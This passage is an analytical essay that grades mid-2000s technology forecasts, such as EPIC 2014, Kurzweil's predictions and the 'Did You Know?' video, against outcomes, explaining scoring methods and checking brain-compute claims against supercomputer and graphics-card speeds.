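# Grading mid-2000s popular technology forecasts against what happened

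## The forecasts of 2003 to 2007 and how they spread

Between 2003 and 2007, several works reached a large audience with predictions about what computers, robots and digital information would do over the coming decades. The earliest was Marshall Brain's *Robotic Nation*, a series of web essays from 2003 about robots and jobs. *EPIC 2014*, a short film about the future of news, followed in 2004. Two more works appeared in 2005: Neild and Pearson's *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, a long list of dated predictions from the British telephone company, and *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006) and *The Expanding Digital Universe* (2007), by Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues at the market-research firm IDC, were company papers on the growth of data. "Did You Know?", also called "Shift Happens", began in August 2006 as slides for a school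 staff meeting and became an online video, probably the most widely seen of these works.

Many other people were making forecasts at the time. Elon University's *Forward 150 / Back 150* collects expert statements from 2000 to 2006 on topics from tracking tags to brain downloading. The works named above stand out because people passed them on, and people pass on startling numbers more readily than cautious ones. Most of the authors also wanted something from their audience, whether a change in schools, a sale or a debate about incomes, and this bears on how they picked their numbers.

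### Robots, incomes and Moore's law

Brain had founded the website HowStuffWorks, and Salon's *Welcome to the machine?* (2003) presented him as a lover of technology who feared what it would do to workers. His essay starts with his children ordering from a kiosk on a family trip to McDonald's and ends with a forecast that robots would hold half of American jobs by about 2050. The essay quickly found readers. Slashdot's *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), a thread on a forum popular with programmers, drew 1,457 comments in July. Wired News ran the story within two weeks, and Kurzweil's own website relayed it in *How Robots Will Steal Your Job* (2003).

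Brain wanted a new way to distribute income. In his *Robotic Nation FAQ* he proposed paying every US citizen $25,000 a year, phased in over one to two decades, and on a companion page, *How would your life change if you received $25,000 per year*, he asked readers to get millions of people talking about it. Such a payment looks urgent only if job losses are large and soon, so he had a reason to favour big totals and early dates. In *How Robots Will Steal Your Job* (2003), Techdirt also suspected a commercial motive, because Brain had written a novel about the same future and had filed for a patent on a system for managing people and machines in shops and fast-food restaurants. None of this makes his numbers wrong. He added up census job counts industry by industry and extrapolated from publicly available chip speeds, and he showed his working, so readers can check each step.

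Much of the essay's timetable depends on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. His law concerns the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip, but Brain stated it as a doubling of "CPU power" every 18 to 24 months, and IBM also described it as a doubling of performance.

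Brain's own figures show how much the two versions of Moore's law can differ. Between the first IBM PC of 1981 and the Pentium 4 of 2000, the transistor count rose about 1,400-fold, from nearly 30,000 to 42 million. Computing speed rose much more. It is usually measured in operations per second, where an operation is an elementary calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The PC's chip ran at 4.7 million cycles per second and took about 80 cycles to multiply two numbers, so it could do roughly 59,000 multiplications a second. A chip that runs at the Pentium 4's 1.5 billion cycles per second and does one multiplication per cycle can do about 25,000 times as many. So anyone who extended Moore's law in Brain's sense was assuming faster clocks and better circuit design as well as more transistors.

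Kurzweil made a broader forecast of the same kind. He had built music synthesizers and reading machines for blind people, and by his own account he began charting technology trends to time his inventions. *The Singularity Is Near* generalises from those charts. Its central thesis, the "law of accelerating returns", is that information technologies improve exponentially, with a new kind of hardware taking over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil wanted to persuade general readers that change would arrive much sooner than intuition suggests. But the book is long and dense, and many people saw its comparison of computers with human brains only in the slides that Fisch made a year later.

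### A film and a list to start arguments

Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson made *EPIC 2014* while they were at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. Thompson (2005) recounted with Sloan that the idea came out of an argument over a newspaper executive's speech during a weekend in Miami in January 2004. They first showed journalists slides about personalised, computer-assembled news, which left them interested but unmoved. A senior colleague told the pair that they had to jolt people, so they retold the idea as a history written from a future in which a merged "Googlezon" has pushed newspapers aside. Thompson told the radio programme On the Media that audiences then went from merely being scared to thinking up solutions.

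After each showing, Sloan and Thompson asked journalists what they would do today to keep their own news organisation from being sidelined. They put the film on the web in November 2004 with almost no explanation, and about a million people had seen it by the following July. *State of the News Media 2005*, an annual survey of American journalism, opened by describing the film, as Snarkmarket's *PEJ Writes Up EPIC* noted. Thompson wrote in 2005 that he and Sloan knew the real 2014 would not resemble theirs. They had chosen the confident tone and the exact years for effect.

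Companies used BT's timeline in a similar way, to open workshops and brainstorms. Ian Neild and Ian Pearson filled it with hundreds of short entries, on subjects from artificial intelligence to wearable technology, and gave each a span of years such as 2008–2012, or a whole decade. They drew on the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and chats with experts. In his introduction, Neild invites readers to ask of every entry whether it is likely and whether its date is too soon or too late. He is inconsistent about whether the entries are predictions. He refers to what he and Pearson "are predicting will happen", then writes in the next sentence, "We are just saying they are possible". An entry that claims only that something is possible cannot turn out false. Dull entries are also of little use in a brainstorm, and nobody taking part loses anything if an entry is ten years early.

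### Two papers for people who buy computer systems

IBM and IDC wrote for managers and used units that most people had never needed. A bit is a single 1 or 0, and eight bits make a byte, about one typed character. Each unit after that is a thousand times the one before: kilobyte, megabyte (enough for a short novel), gigabyte, terabyte, petabyte, exabyte, zettabyte. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

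Four storage and infrastructure specialists contributed to IBM's paper, which warned that companies were dumping data on cheap disks and would soon be unable to find anything. It recommended "information lifecycle management", or deciding early what to keep and what to delete, for which IBM sold consulting, software and hardware. The paper criticises rivals who offered "nothing but storage", though its own list of successes includes several IBM disk and storage systems. Its famous forecast, that within four years the world's information would be doubling every 11 hours, is a single sentence that begins "It is projected" and gives no source. In July 2010, when the four years were up, the trade site TMCnet was still recommending the paper as a "classic" in *A Good Network Management Consideration*.

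IDC's paper also had a commercial backer, its sponsor EMC, which makes storage equipment. One of its conclusions is that organisations will need "more storage, and more intelligent storage". But Gantz and colleagues explained how they got their totals. They listed 49 classes of device and application that create digital information, estimated how many photos, calls, songs and files each produced in a year, converted these to megabytes, and multiplied by the number of copies. For 2006 this gave 161 exabytes. They kept the total down by assuming compressed images and counting no copies of ordinary phone calls. Their definition raised it by including copies, which made up about three quarters of the total, and television that people watched without recording. A large total suited both EMC and IBM, but readers can examine how IDC reached its number, whereas IBM's comes with no method to examine.

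### "Did You Know?"

In August 2006, administrators at Arapahoe High School in Centennial, Colorado, asked Karl Fisch, a former mathematics teacher who was now the school's technology coordinator, to speak at a staff meeting a few days before the pupils arrived. He recalled in *A short conversation with...Karl Fisch* (2011) that he nearly refused, because he thought such a meeting was a horrible place to have a conversation. Instead he made slides over a weekend, hoping that the conversation would happen afterwards in the corridors. The first eight slides were about the school, and the rest covered China and India, future jobs, the growth of information, and computers that would overtake the human brain. According to the blog Postkiwi, he took material from the education speakers David Warlick and Ian Jukes, the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, and Kurzweil.

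Fisch (2007), in *Over two million served*, describes how the slides spread. On 15 August he posted them on his blog, partly so that colleagues could show them to their families, and within ten days three other education bloggers had written about or linked to them. By October they were spreading beyond schools, and an employee of the software company SAP sent them to the investor Brad Feld, who recommended them on his blog in *Shift happens* (2006). The same month a school superintendent in California told Fisch (2006) that he would show them to his board. He had already written to the district's kindergartners that standards must rise "given the facts provided in your presentation".

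Scott McLeod, a professor of education, posted a remix on 19 January 2007. As he explained in Big Think's *Gone Fischin'*, he cut the slides about Fisch's school, added one about the social network MySpace and brought the running time to 6 minutes 5 seconds. A student uploaded it to YouTube the same day, a second upload in February became popular, and someone neither man could identify started an email chain with a direct link. Fisch thought that removing the school slides had made the video's success possible but also changed its meaning. It now opened with the populations of China and India, and many viewers focused on that part.

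In March 2007 Fisch estimated the video's audience at two million. He added up the counters on video sites, which showed about 1,047,000 views on one site, 650,000 across YouTube and 122,000 on MySpace, and assumed another 500,000 for a site that published no figure. The counters recorded views rather than people, but they left out showings in staff rooms and conference halls, and he suspected the true figure was above three million. The makers' *History of the Presentation* gives at least 5 million online viewers by June 2007, and later at least 20 million for the old and new versions together. These are rough estimates by the people who made the video, but they are good enough to show that it reached millions.

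Version 2.0 appeared in June 2007, after the design company XPLANE offered to redo the graphics for free. According to the makers' page, *Various Versions and Source Files*, they also fixed some errors, replaced music that infringed copyright, added discussion prompts and toned down "what some perceived as alarmism about globalism", but the original stayed in circulation. Version 3.0, made with the record company Sony BMG in October 2008, was a remake of version 1.0 and went back to its sources. A fourth version followed in 2009 for a conference of *The Economist*, and a fifth in 2011 for an education campaign in Iowa. Ride the Wave Foundation's *Did You Know?* (2014) includes another version, which David S. Rose updated to early 2012 for Singularity University, a training institute that Kurzweil had co-founded.

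Fisch and McLeod were open about the quality of their evidence. On their *Sources* page, they concede that some sources, particularly for the original, are not "hard" or "scholarly", but hold that the overall trends deserve discussion anyway. Fisch had gone further in March 2007 and graded his own slides group by group. He rated the population figures as good, several others as second-hand or third-hand, and a comparison of spending on education research as "bad". He was "uncomfortable with citing something that could be completely false" when it came to a quotation about the jobs of the future. He used "England" on one slide although he knew that "Great Britain" was correct, partly because the shorter name flowed better. He considered the brain slides the best documented of all, on the strength of Kurzweil's book, although online commenters attacked them more than almost any others.

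A shaky figure did little harm in a staff meeting, since Fisch cared about the trend and colleagues could ask him about the number the next day, but strangers had no such chance. The finance magazine Euromoney printed some of the claims in *Did you know?*, including the dates by which computers would match the brain, and cited Fisch's presentation as the source. It left out Kurzweil's name, which would have led readers to his calculations.

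Many of the dates in these works, from 2010 to 2025, have passed. We can now ask which kinds of claim came true, whether claims with a visible calculation behind them did better than those without, and how far the failures justify doubting today's predictions about artificial intelligence.

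## Turning a forecast into claims that can be scored

Two people can grade the same forecast in good faith and get very different scores. Kurzweil rated the predictions for 2009 in his earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as 86% accurate, while one group of volunteers put the figure at 42% and another at 30%. Most of that gap comes from choices about what to count and how to interpret it. If a grader writes down those choices before looking at the outcomes, other people can check the score.

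### From a text to a list of claims

The grader first fixes the list of claims, each a single statement from the forecast that can be true or false by itself. It is safest to take every claim in a chapter or set of slides, or to draw some at random, because people who work from memory tend to recall the striking hits or the embarrassing misses, depending on what they think of the forecaster. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions at random before he organised a larger test. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reasonably complains about a commentator who called three of his predictions accurate and five false but left out almost all the others. A review is suspect if it doesn't give the total number of predictions, or if that total changes. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in early 2010, and 147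 by October.

Next the grader splits compound sentences. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, wrote in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that surely no one would disagree if the sentence had stopped halfway. If the sentence is graded whole, a generous grader passes it on the first half while a strict one fails it on the second. Splitting it separates the true claim about sizes and shapes from the doubtful one about clothing and jewellery.

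Splitting a forecast into separate claims can also inflate its score. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but noted that the second was only trivially true. A forecaster can reach almost any score by adding enough statements that were already true at the time of writing. Dependent claims distort the total too. A reader of Armstrong's results noted that someone could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together. So it helps to report claims of no change separately, and to count a group of dependent claims once.

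Each claim then needs a deadline, a measure and a data source. The deadline is the date by which the forecaster expects the claim to be true. If a forecast gives a span of years, as BT's timeline does, the fair deadline is the last year of the span. The measure determines whether the claim counts as true. Kurzweil claimed that by 2009 people would mainly use portable computers, and he judged this by sales figures. The research firm iSuppli had found that laptops outsold desktops for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. But people keep computers for years, so laptops would have overtaken desktops later in a count of machines in use. Either measure is defensible if the grader chooses it before seeing which one gives the more favorable result.

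Much of the difficulty in scoring forecasts comes from words such as "common", "typical" and "in use", which don't specify a number. Kurzweil predicted that 3-D chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be common in 2009, and he later maintained that many if not most new chips were 3-D. Rennie called them a niche product. He cited a 2008 market survey that projected they would have only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest even in 2015. Nobody had settled what share counts as "common", so the two men ended up arguing about what the word meant.

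Rennie also used a good test for loose readings, which is to check whether they were already true when the forecaster spoke. In February 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that by 2010 computers would "disappear" into clothing and the environment. If smartphones and tablets count as disappearing, this had already happened, since people could buy a BlackBerry or a Treo phone in 2002. That reading leaves only the prediction that such devices would get better and more popular.

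The grader also records each claim's type. Kurzweil, for example, expected that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. "A phone will be able to translate a conversation" is a capability claim, because it concerns what a machine can do. "People will commonly use such phones" is an adoption claim, because it concerns whether a technology is widely used. "Fewer people will study foreign languages" would be a consequence claim, about a technology's effect on employment, the economy or society. "Translation errors will halve every three years" would be a trend claim, in which a measured quantity keeps changing at a stated rate or reaches a stated level.

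One working phone settles the capability claim, but the adoption claim needs a count of users. Graders often use evidence of capability to support an adoption claim. Kurzweil did this when he defended his forecast of "commonly used" translating phones by pointing to apps released a few months or weeks before the deadline, though he added that one had briefly topped the iPhone chart in Japan.

Finally, the grader tries to trace any number in the claim to a measurement or a model. If the only source is another article or video, the figure is unsourced, as in IBM's forecast that information would double every 11 hours. Sourcing matters most when a claim fails, because a failed extrapolation from real data is evidence about the trend or the method, while a failed unsourced figure shows little except that the number was wrong.

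### Five grades and a second grader

A claim whose deadline lies ahead is "not yet due" and gets no grade. The rest get one of five:

- **True:** the claim met its yardstick by its deadline.
- **True but late:** it missed the deadline but has met the yardstick since. The grader records when.
- **Partly true:** it came close to the yardstick, or held for only some of the people or places it covered, and the grader cannot usefully split it further.
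- **False:** it missed the deadline and still has not met the yardstick.
- **Cannot be scored:** no outcome could have shown it to be false, or nobody has the data.

Graders should reserve "true but late" for predictions that have already come true. Kurzweil had a category called "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two, but those predictions were false at the time of grading. A later grader could raise the grade. A prediction that came true only temporarily should not earn "true but late" either. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019, and the pandemic made that so for a while in 2020. Armstrong, who was collecting grades for the 2019 predictions that spring, told his volunteers to ignore the pandemic.

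Each use of "cannot be scored" needs a stated reason, because an admirer can use it to hide misses and a tired grader can use it to avoid looking things up. Some claims do belong in this category. In Armstrong's gradings of the 2009 predictions, volunteers consistently found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide.

In the last step, a second person grades the same list with the same yardsticks, without seeing the first set of grades. If the two graders disagree about a claim, its wording is usually at fault, and they should fix the yardstick instead of averaging the grades. They should also report the number of disagreements with the results. If more graders are available, half of them can grade the opposite claim. If 60% of one group accept that a technology is "common" and 60% of the other accept that it is "not common", the word is too vague to grade.

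### *EPIC 2014*, claim by claim

Sloan and Thompson's film about the future of news is a good exercise because they wrote it as a history with a year for every event. In *maxfax 11*, a column for the cable-television trade, Paul Maxwell picked out the main ones: Google, Amazon and the video-recorder company TiVo have become "Googlezon", and *The New York Times* takes itself offline, sues for copyright infringement and loses in the Supreme Court. Other events lead up to these, and the film ends with a computer system called EPIC that makes news for each reader without journalists.

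That last item needs splitting, because choosing existing stories for each reader is much easier than writing new ones, and doing either without journalists is a separate claim. The mergers and the lawsuit fit best as consequence claims, since the film presents them as effects of new technology on the news business.

| Claim | Kind | Deadline | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft buys the social network Friendster | consequence | 2005 | false |
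| Google gives everyone unlimited space to store and publish anything | adoption | 2005 | partly true |
| Google and Amazon merge | consequence | 2008 | false |
| *The New York Times* sues the merged company and loses in the Supreme Court | consequence | 2011 | false |
| Computers choose the news for each reader, and this is in wide use | adoption | 2014 | true |
| Computers write a separate story for each reader from many sources | capability | 2014 | true but late |
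| News no longer needs journalists | consequence | 2014 | false |
| *The New York Times* leaves the web and becomes a print newsletter | consequence | 2014 | false |

Three of these grades need explaining. Google did build online storage and publishing for the public, but later than 2005 and with limits on space, so that claim is graded "partly true". By 2014 Facebook's news feed was choosing stories for each user. Google News already picked stories by computer in 2004, but not for each reader, so that claim did more than describe the present. No news service could write a new story for each reader in 2014. Chatbots that search the web and summarise several reports on request can do it now, though they still depend on journalists for most of the facts.

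The film's eight claims therefore get one "true", one "true but late", one "partly true" and five "false". The lawsuit could not have happened without the merger, so a grader who counts the two as one claim would report four false out of seven.

Other reviewers were kinder. John Battelle, a journalist who helped found *Wired*, revisited the film in 2011 and thought it had the overarching trends right but the timeline and details "utterly wrong". He gave it credit for the Google storage service, an early picture of cloud computing, and for the idea that social news would matter. But Google and Amazon were becoming enemies, and new companies such as Facebook and Twitter had taken the roles that the film gave to the old giants. In 2014 The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, also found that the makers had foreseen the benefits and dangers of personalised media but got some details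 wrong.

In *EPIC 2014: The Best/Worst Forecast Ever Made?*, Kristan Wheaton (2019) wrote that almost none of the film's specific predictions had come true, and that in this sense they were perhaps the worst set ever made. Near the end of the film, the narrator describes EPIC as deep and broad for the savviest readers, but for too many others "merely a collection of trivia, much of it untrue". Wheaton replaced "EPIC" with "internet" in that passage and judged it one of the best long-range forecasts he had seen.

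The description is apt, but it can't be scored as a claim because nobody has said how little trivia, or how few readers, would make it false. Substituting the internet for EPIC also makes the description easier to accept, since the internet, unlike EPIC, isn't one company's product. A reader in 2004 might well have agreed with the same description of the web at that time.

Wheaton expected this kind of objection. He argues that researchers have learned mostly about yes-or-no questions, which are easier to study, while open ones like "What will the media landscape look like in 2014?" seem more important. That is a fair warning against discarding whatever a grader cannot score. Still, one part of the film's theme, that computers would choose each person's news, was specific enough to grade, and it came true. Sloan and Thompson deserve credit for it, but the mood of the closing passage is much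 weaker evidence of their foresight.

### Why detailed stories fail as wholes

The film began as nearly a single claim. Thompson recalled that he and Sloan had been discussing *Ultima Online*, a game that its players change for one another by playing, and wondered whether news could work the same way, with computers assembling stories from a shared database of facts. When they retold this idea as history, they dropped most of the detail about the database and added companies, products and a court case. The changes made the film easier to remember but much less likely to come true as a whole.

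Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, and none of them affects the others. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance falls to about 33% for the first five steps and about 11% for all ten. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

Real steps affect one another, but that alone doesn't make the whole story much more likely. If each step has an 80% chance *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, the chance of all ten is still 11%. The whole story becomes much more likely only if one early event makes the later ones nearly certain. In the extreme case, all ten happen together or not at all, and the chance is 80%. With such a link, though, one failure also prevents the rest. In *EPIC 2014*, the merger never happened, so neither did the lawsuit that depended on it.

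If a forecast has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the forecaster will get eight right on average and can honestly report a good score. But all ten will come true only about 11% of the time. The score on individual steps is the better measure of the forecaster. The 11% matters more to anyone whose plans depend on the whole story, such as an investor in a company that needs all ten steps.

### How far graders agree: the case of Kurzweil

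Kurzweil deserves credit for attaching dates to his predictions, which has allowed several people to grade them. His own first count, which IEEE Spectrum printed, covered 108 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 89 of them "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 "just wrong". The first two groups make up 94% of the total. In October 2010 he published a longer analysis of 147 predictions for 2009, rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups there make up the 86% that his supporters quote.

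Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings he could find, so he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two internet forums to grade them (*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, 2013). Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them graded statements. Each got the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have graded the same ones. They used a five-point scale of "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" and "false". Of their assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded statements from the same list, and 30% of their assessments were on the true side and 57% on the false side.

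In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 105 statements and 34 graders, who made 3,078 assessments in total. About half of the assessments were "false", roughly 15% were "weakly false", and about a quarter were true to some degree. Two years later the programmer Dan Luu graded a different list, a Wikipedia summary that draws on several of Kurzweil's books, and judged 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate (7%) to be correct.

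| Grading | List | On the true side | On the false side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's first count, in IEEE Spectrum | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, first group | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, Youtopia group | same 172 statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
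| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions for various years | 7% | 93% |

Even the outsiders agreed only moderately. Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades for each 2019 statement, and the average was 0.97. On his scale, the standard deviation would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over all five options, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and half "false". The graders were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they graded "false".

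Luu objected that Armstrong's percentages count assessments rather than predictions, which matters when volunteers skip some of the list. In the 2019 data, the average grade rounds to "true" for 3 of the 105 statements and to "false" for 32. A few dissenters can pull a statement's average away from either end of the scale, but this effect is equally strong at both ends, so it doesn't explain the difference.

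### Where the gap comes from

For the 2009 predictions, we can roughly separate the causes. Credit for near misses had the smallest effect. Without his 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's score falls from 86% to 78%. Splitting predictions into separate statements could account for somewhat more. Armstrong had 25 more statements than Kurzweil, and if each extra one was a false half that Kurzweil had left attached to a true one, the score falls further, to 115 out of 172, or 67%. This bound is rough because the two men may have divided the book differently throughout. Even at 67%, Kurzweil's score is 25 percentage points above that of the friendlier group of volunteers, who graded the same book for the same year. Generous reading is the most likely explanation for most of that gap.

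His own analysis supports this. He marked the claim about computers in clothing and jewellery "correct", and his evidence included music players that clip to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He rated "essentially correct" his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he imagined someone at a desk and counted the phone, camera, music player, headset, notebook and printer, noting that some of these contain more than one computer. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil writes "common" for anything on the market and "typical" for anything that would not surprise us. That seems about right, and a score near 86% is not very surprising under those definitions.

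Luu's 7% has the opposite problem. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Luu marked this false because of the word "and". Neural networks were in wide use by 2019, and one of Armstrong's readers thought that most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Splitting the prediction in two would have given Kurzweil one of his better hits for neural networks and a miss for genetic algorithms. Luu's list also left out some well-known predictions, including a correct one that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 and a very wrong one about life expectancy. So the 7% is a strict score for the predictions an encyclopedia selected, and we should not read it as a correction of the 86%.

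Kurzweil has replied to his critics at length. Besides complaining about selective lists, he argues that critics misread him, grading him as if he had said "most" or "all" when he had said only that something would be "common" or would exist. His objection is sometimes fair. He never claimed that displays that project images onto the eye would be widespread, and such displays did exist. But Luu noted that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so the claim predicted very little if it meant only that such displays would exist.

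He also thinks that near misses should count, because his critics had said he was off by decades or centuries, or that what he predicted would never happen. If a machine passes for human in 2033 instead of 2029, he will lose a bet, but his view of the future will have been closer to the truth than his opponent's. The same goes for his prediction of a supercomputer performing 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. One critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong", but IBM was already building such a machine, due to start operating in 2012.

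This is a good argument for keeping "true but late" separate from "false", but a poor one for merging it with "true". Kurzweil says he specified his predictions by decade, but the chapter in question opens with "It is now 2009". He also took up forecasting to time inventions, where a few years can decide whether a product succeeds. Rennie pointed out that anyone who had entered the market ten years earlier with products relying on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could be in trouble.

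None of these percentages measures skill by itself, because they don't account for how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong told his 2020 volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. He reasoned that even 30% was well above chance, and concluded from the 2009 results that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy. His readers asked what score chance would give, and nobody had a good answer. They also argued at length over whether anyone in 1999 could have taken another decade of rapid Chinese growth for granted. It is very hard to judge in hindsight how surprising a prediction was, so the most useful comparison would be with other people's predictions from the same year.

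BT has also published a high score. Its announcement of its 2005 timeline, *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, gives the first edition, from the early 1990s, an accuracy of 80 to 90%. It mentions text messages, email spam and web search engines among the successes, but it does not list the predictions or explain who graded them and how, so nobody can check the figure. Kurzweil's 86% looks generous, but he printed every prediction with his reasons, which allowed other people to find the jacket with the pockets.

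## Grading the claims about computing power and cheap computers

"Did You Know?" ends with three predictions comparing computers with people. It predicts that a supercomputer will exceed the computing capability of the human brain by 2013, that a $1,000 computer will do so by 2023, and that a $1,000 computer will exceed the capability of the whole human race by 2049. These are trend claims, and the computer half of each is fairly easy to check, but the brain half is much harder because a brain doesn't do arithmetic and has no speed to look up.

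### How many operations a second is a brain worth?

The dates and the estimate of the brain's computing power behind them both come from Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 quadrillion, operations per second. By 2005 he had rounded this to 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he also gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures the finer behaviour of every neuron and connection.

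Other estimates of the brain's computing power were lower. In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina. Programs that detect edges and motion about as well as the retina need a billion instructions a second, and the whole brain is 100,000 times larger, so he arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Marshall Brain used 10¹⁵ in *Robotic Nation* without deriving it.

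The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, made a more careful estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, which cross connections called synapses. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each of these, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second in total. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ are needed. Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second is at least 200 times Carlsmith's firing rate, which is the main reason his figure is higher than Carlsmith's best guess.

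Carlsmith cautioned that such a number is an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum, just as a bridge may contain more bricks than it needs. His figures also assume the right software, which may be very hard to write.

Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸. For a full emulation of the brain's biology, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

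### A supercomputer by 2013

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of equations, using 64-bit arithmetic. In November 2011 Japan's K computer reached 10.5 quadrillion operations per second, just above Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. The American machines Sequoia and Titan reached 16.3 and 17.6 quadrillion in 2012, and China's Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 quadrillion in June 2013. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists higher figures for Titan and Tianhe-2, 27 and 55 quadrillion, because those are theoretical peaks rather than measured speeds.

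The claim is **true** by the figure its source used, and Tianhe-2 also beat the older figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ half a year before the deadline. Kurzweil had been more optimistic than the slides. In Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil: It will be everything*, an interview about his 2005 book, he expected two Japanese supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ by 2010. The K computer reached that figure about a year late.

Experts at the time disagreed about whether a computer had already overtaken the brain. Scientific American's *Computers versus Brains* put the K computer at four times the speed of a brain. Hans Werner Meuer, a co-founder of the TOP500 list, thought simulating a brain would take a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second. In Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*, he expected such a machine by 2019. Louisiana Tech University estimates that a real-time simulation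 would take 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per second. In 2022, the American machine Frontier became the first on the TOP500 list to pass 10¹⁸.

By Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, however, the claim described something that had already happened. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that speed in 2005, a year before Fisch made his slides.

All of these figures count arithmetic, which suits computers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring communication instead, by how quickly a machine can follow links through a huge random network. This would be a more demanding comparison, since a supercomputer can be very fast at arithmetic and still spend much of its time waiting for data.

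### A $1,000 computer by 2023

Kurzweil got his dates for cheap computers by fitting a curve to the price and speed of twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent in the formula itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks instead of staying fixed as it would in ordinary exponential growth. It falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. The formula gives 10¹⁶ in 2023 and 10²⁶ just before 2049, which are the dates in the video. But in August 2005 he told Forbes that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ by around 2020, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005).

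Graphics cards are the cheapest source of arithmetic in a home computer, so they are the most favorable test of the claim. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, on sale for $999 from December 2022, has a peak speed of 61 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 123 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is the fairer comparison, because neural networks run well on low-precision numbers and Kurzweil had such calculations in mind. In 2001 he assumed that they would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. Even so, 10¹⁶ is about 80 times higher than 123 trillion, and the $999 doesn't cover the rest of the computer.

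A more generous grader could adjust for inflation, since Kurzweil plotted his data in constant dollars. In 2023, $1,000 in 2005 dollars was worth about $1,560, almost enough for Nvidia's RTX 4090 at $1,599. That card could do 661 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is still 15 times too slow. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025 at $1,999, does about 1,700 trillion, but on numbers of just 4 bits. The claim is therefore **false**, and not yet "true but late".

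The next table compares other estimates of the brain's computing power with the same two measures, TOP500 speed and 16-bit operations on a card costing about $1,000.

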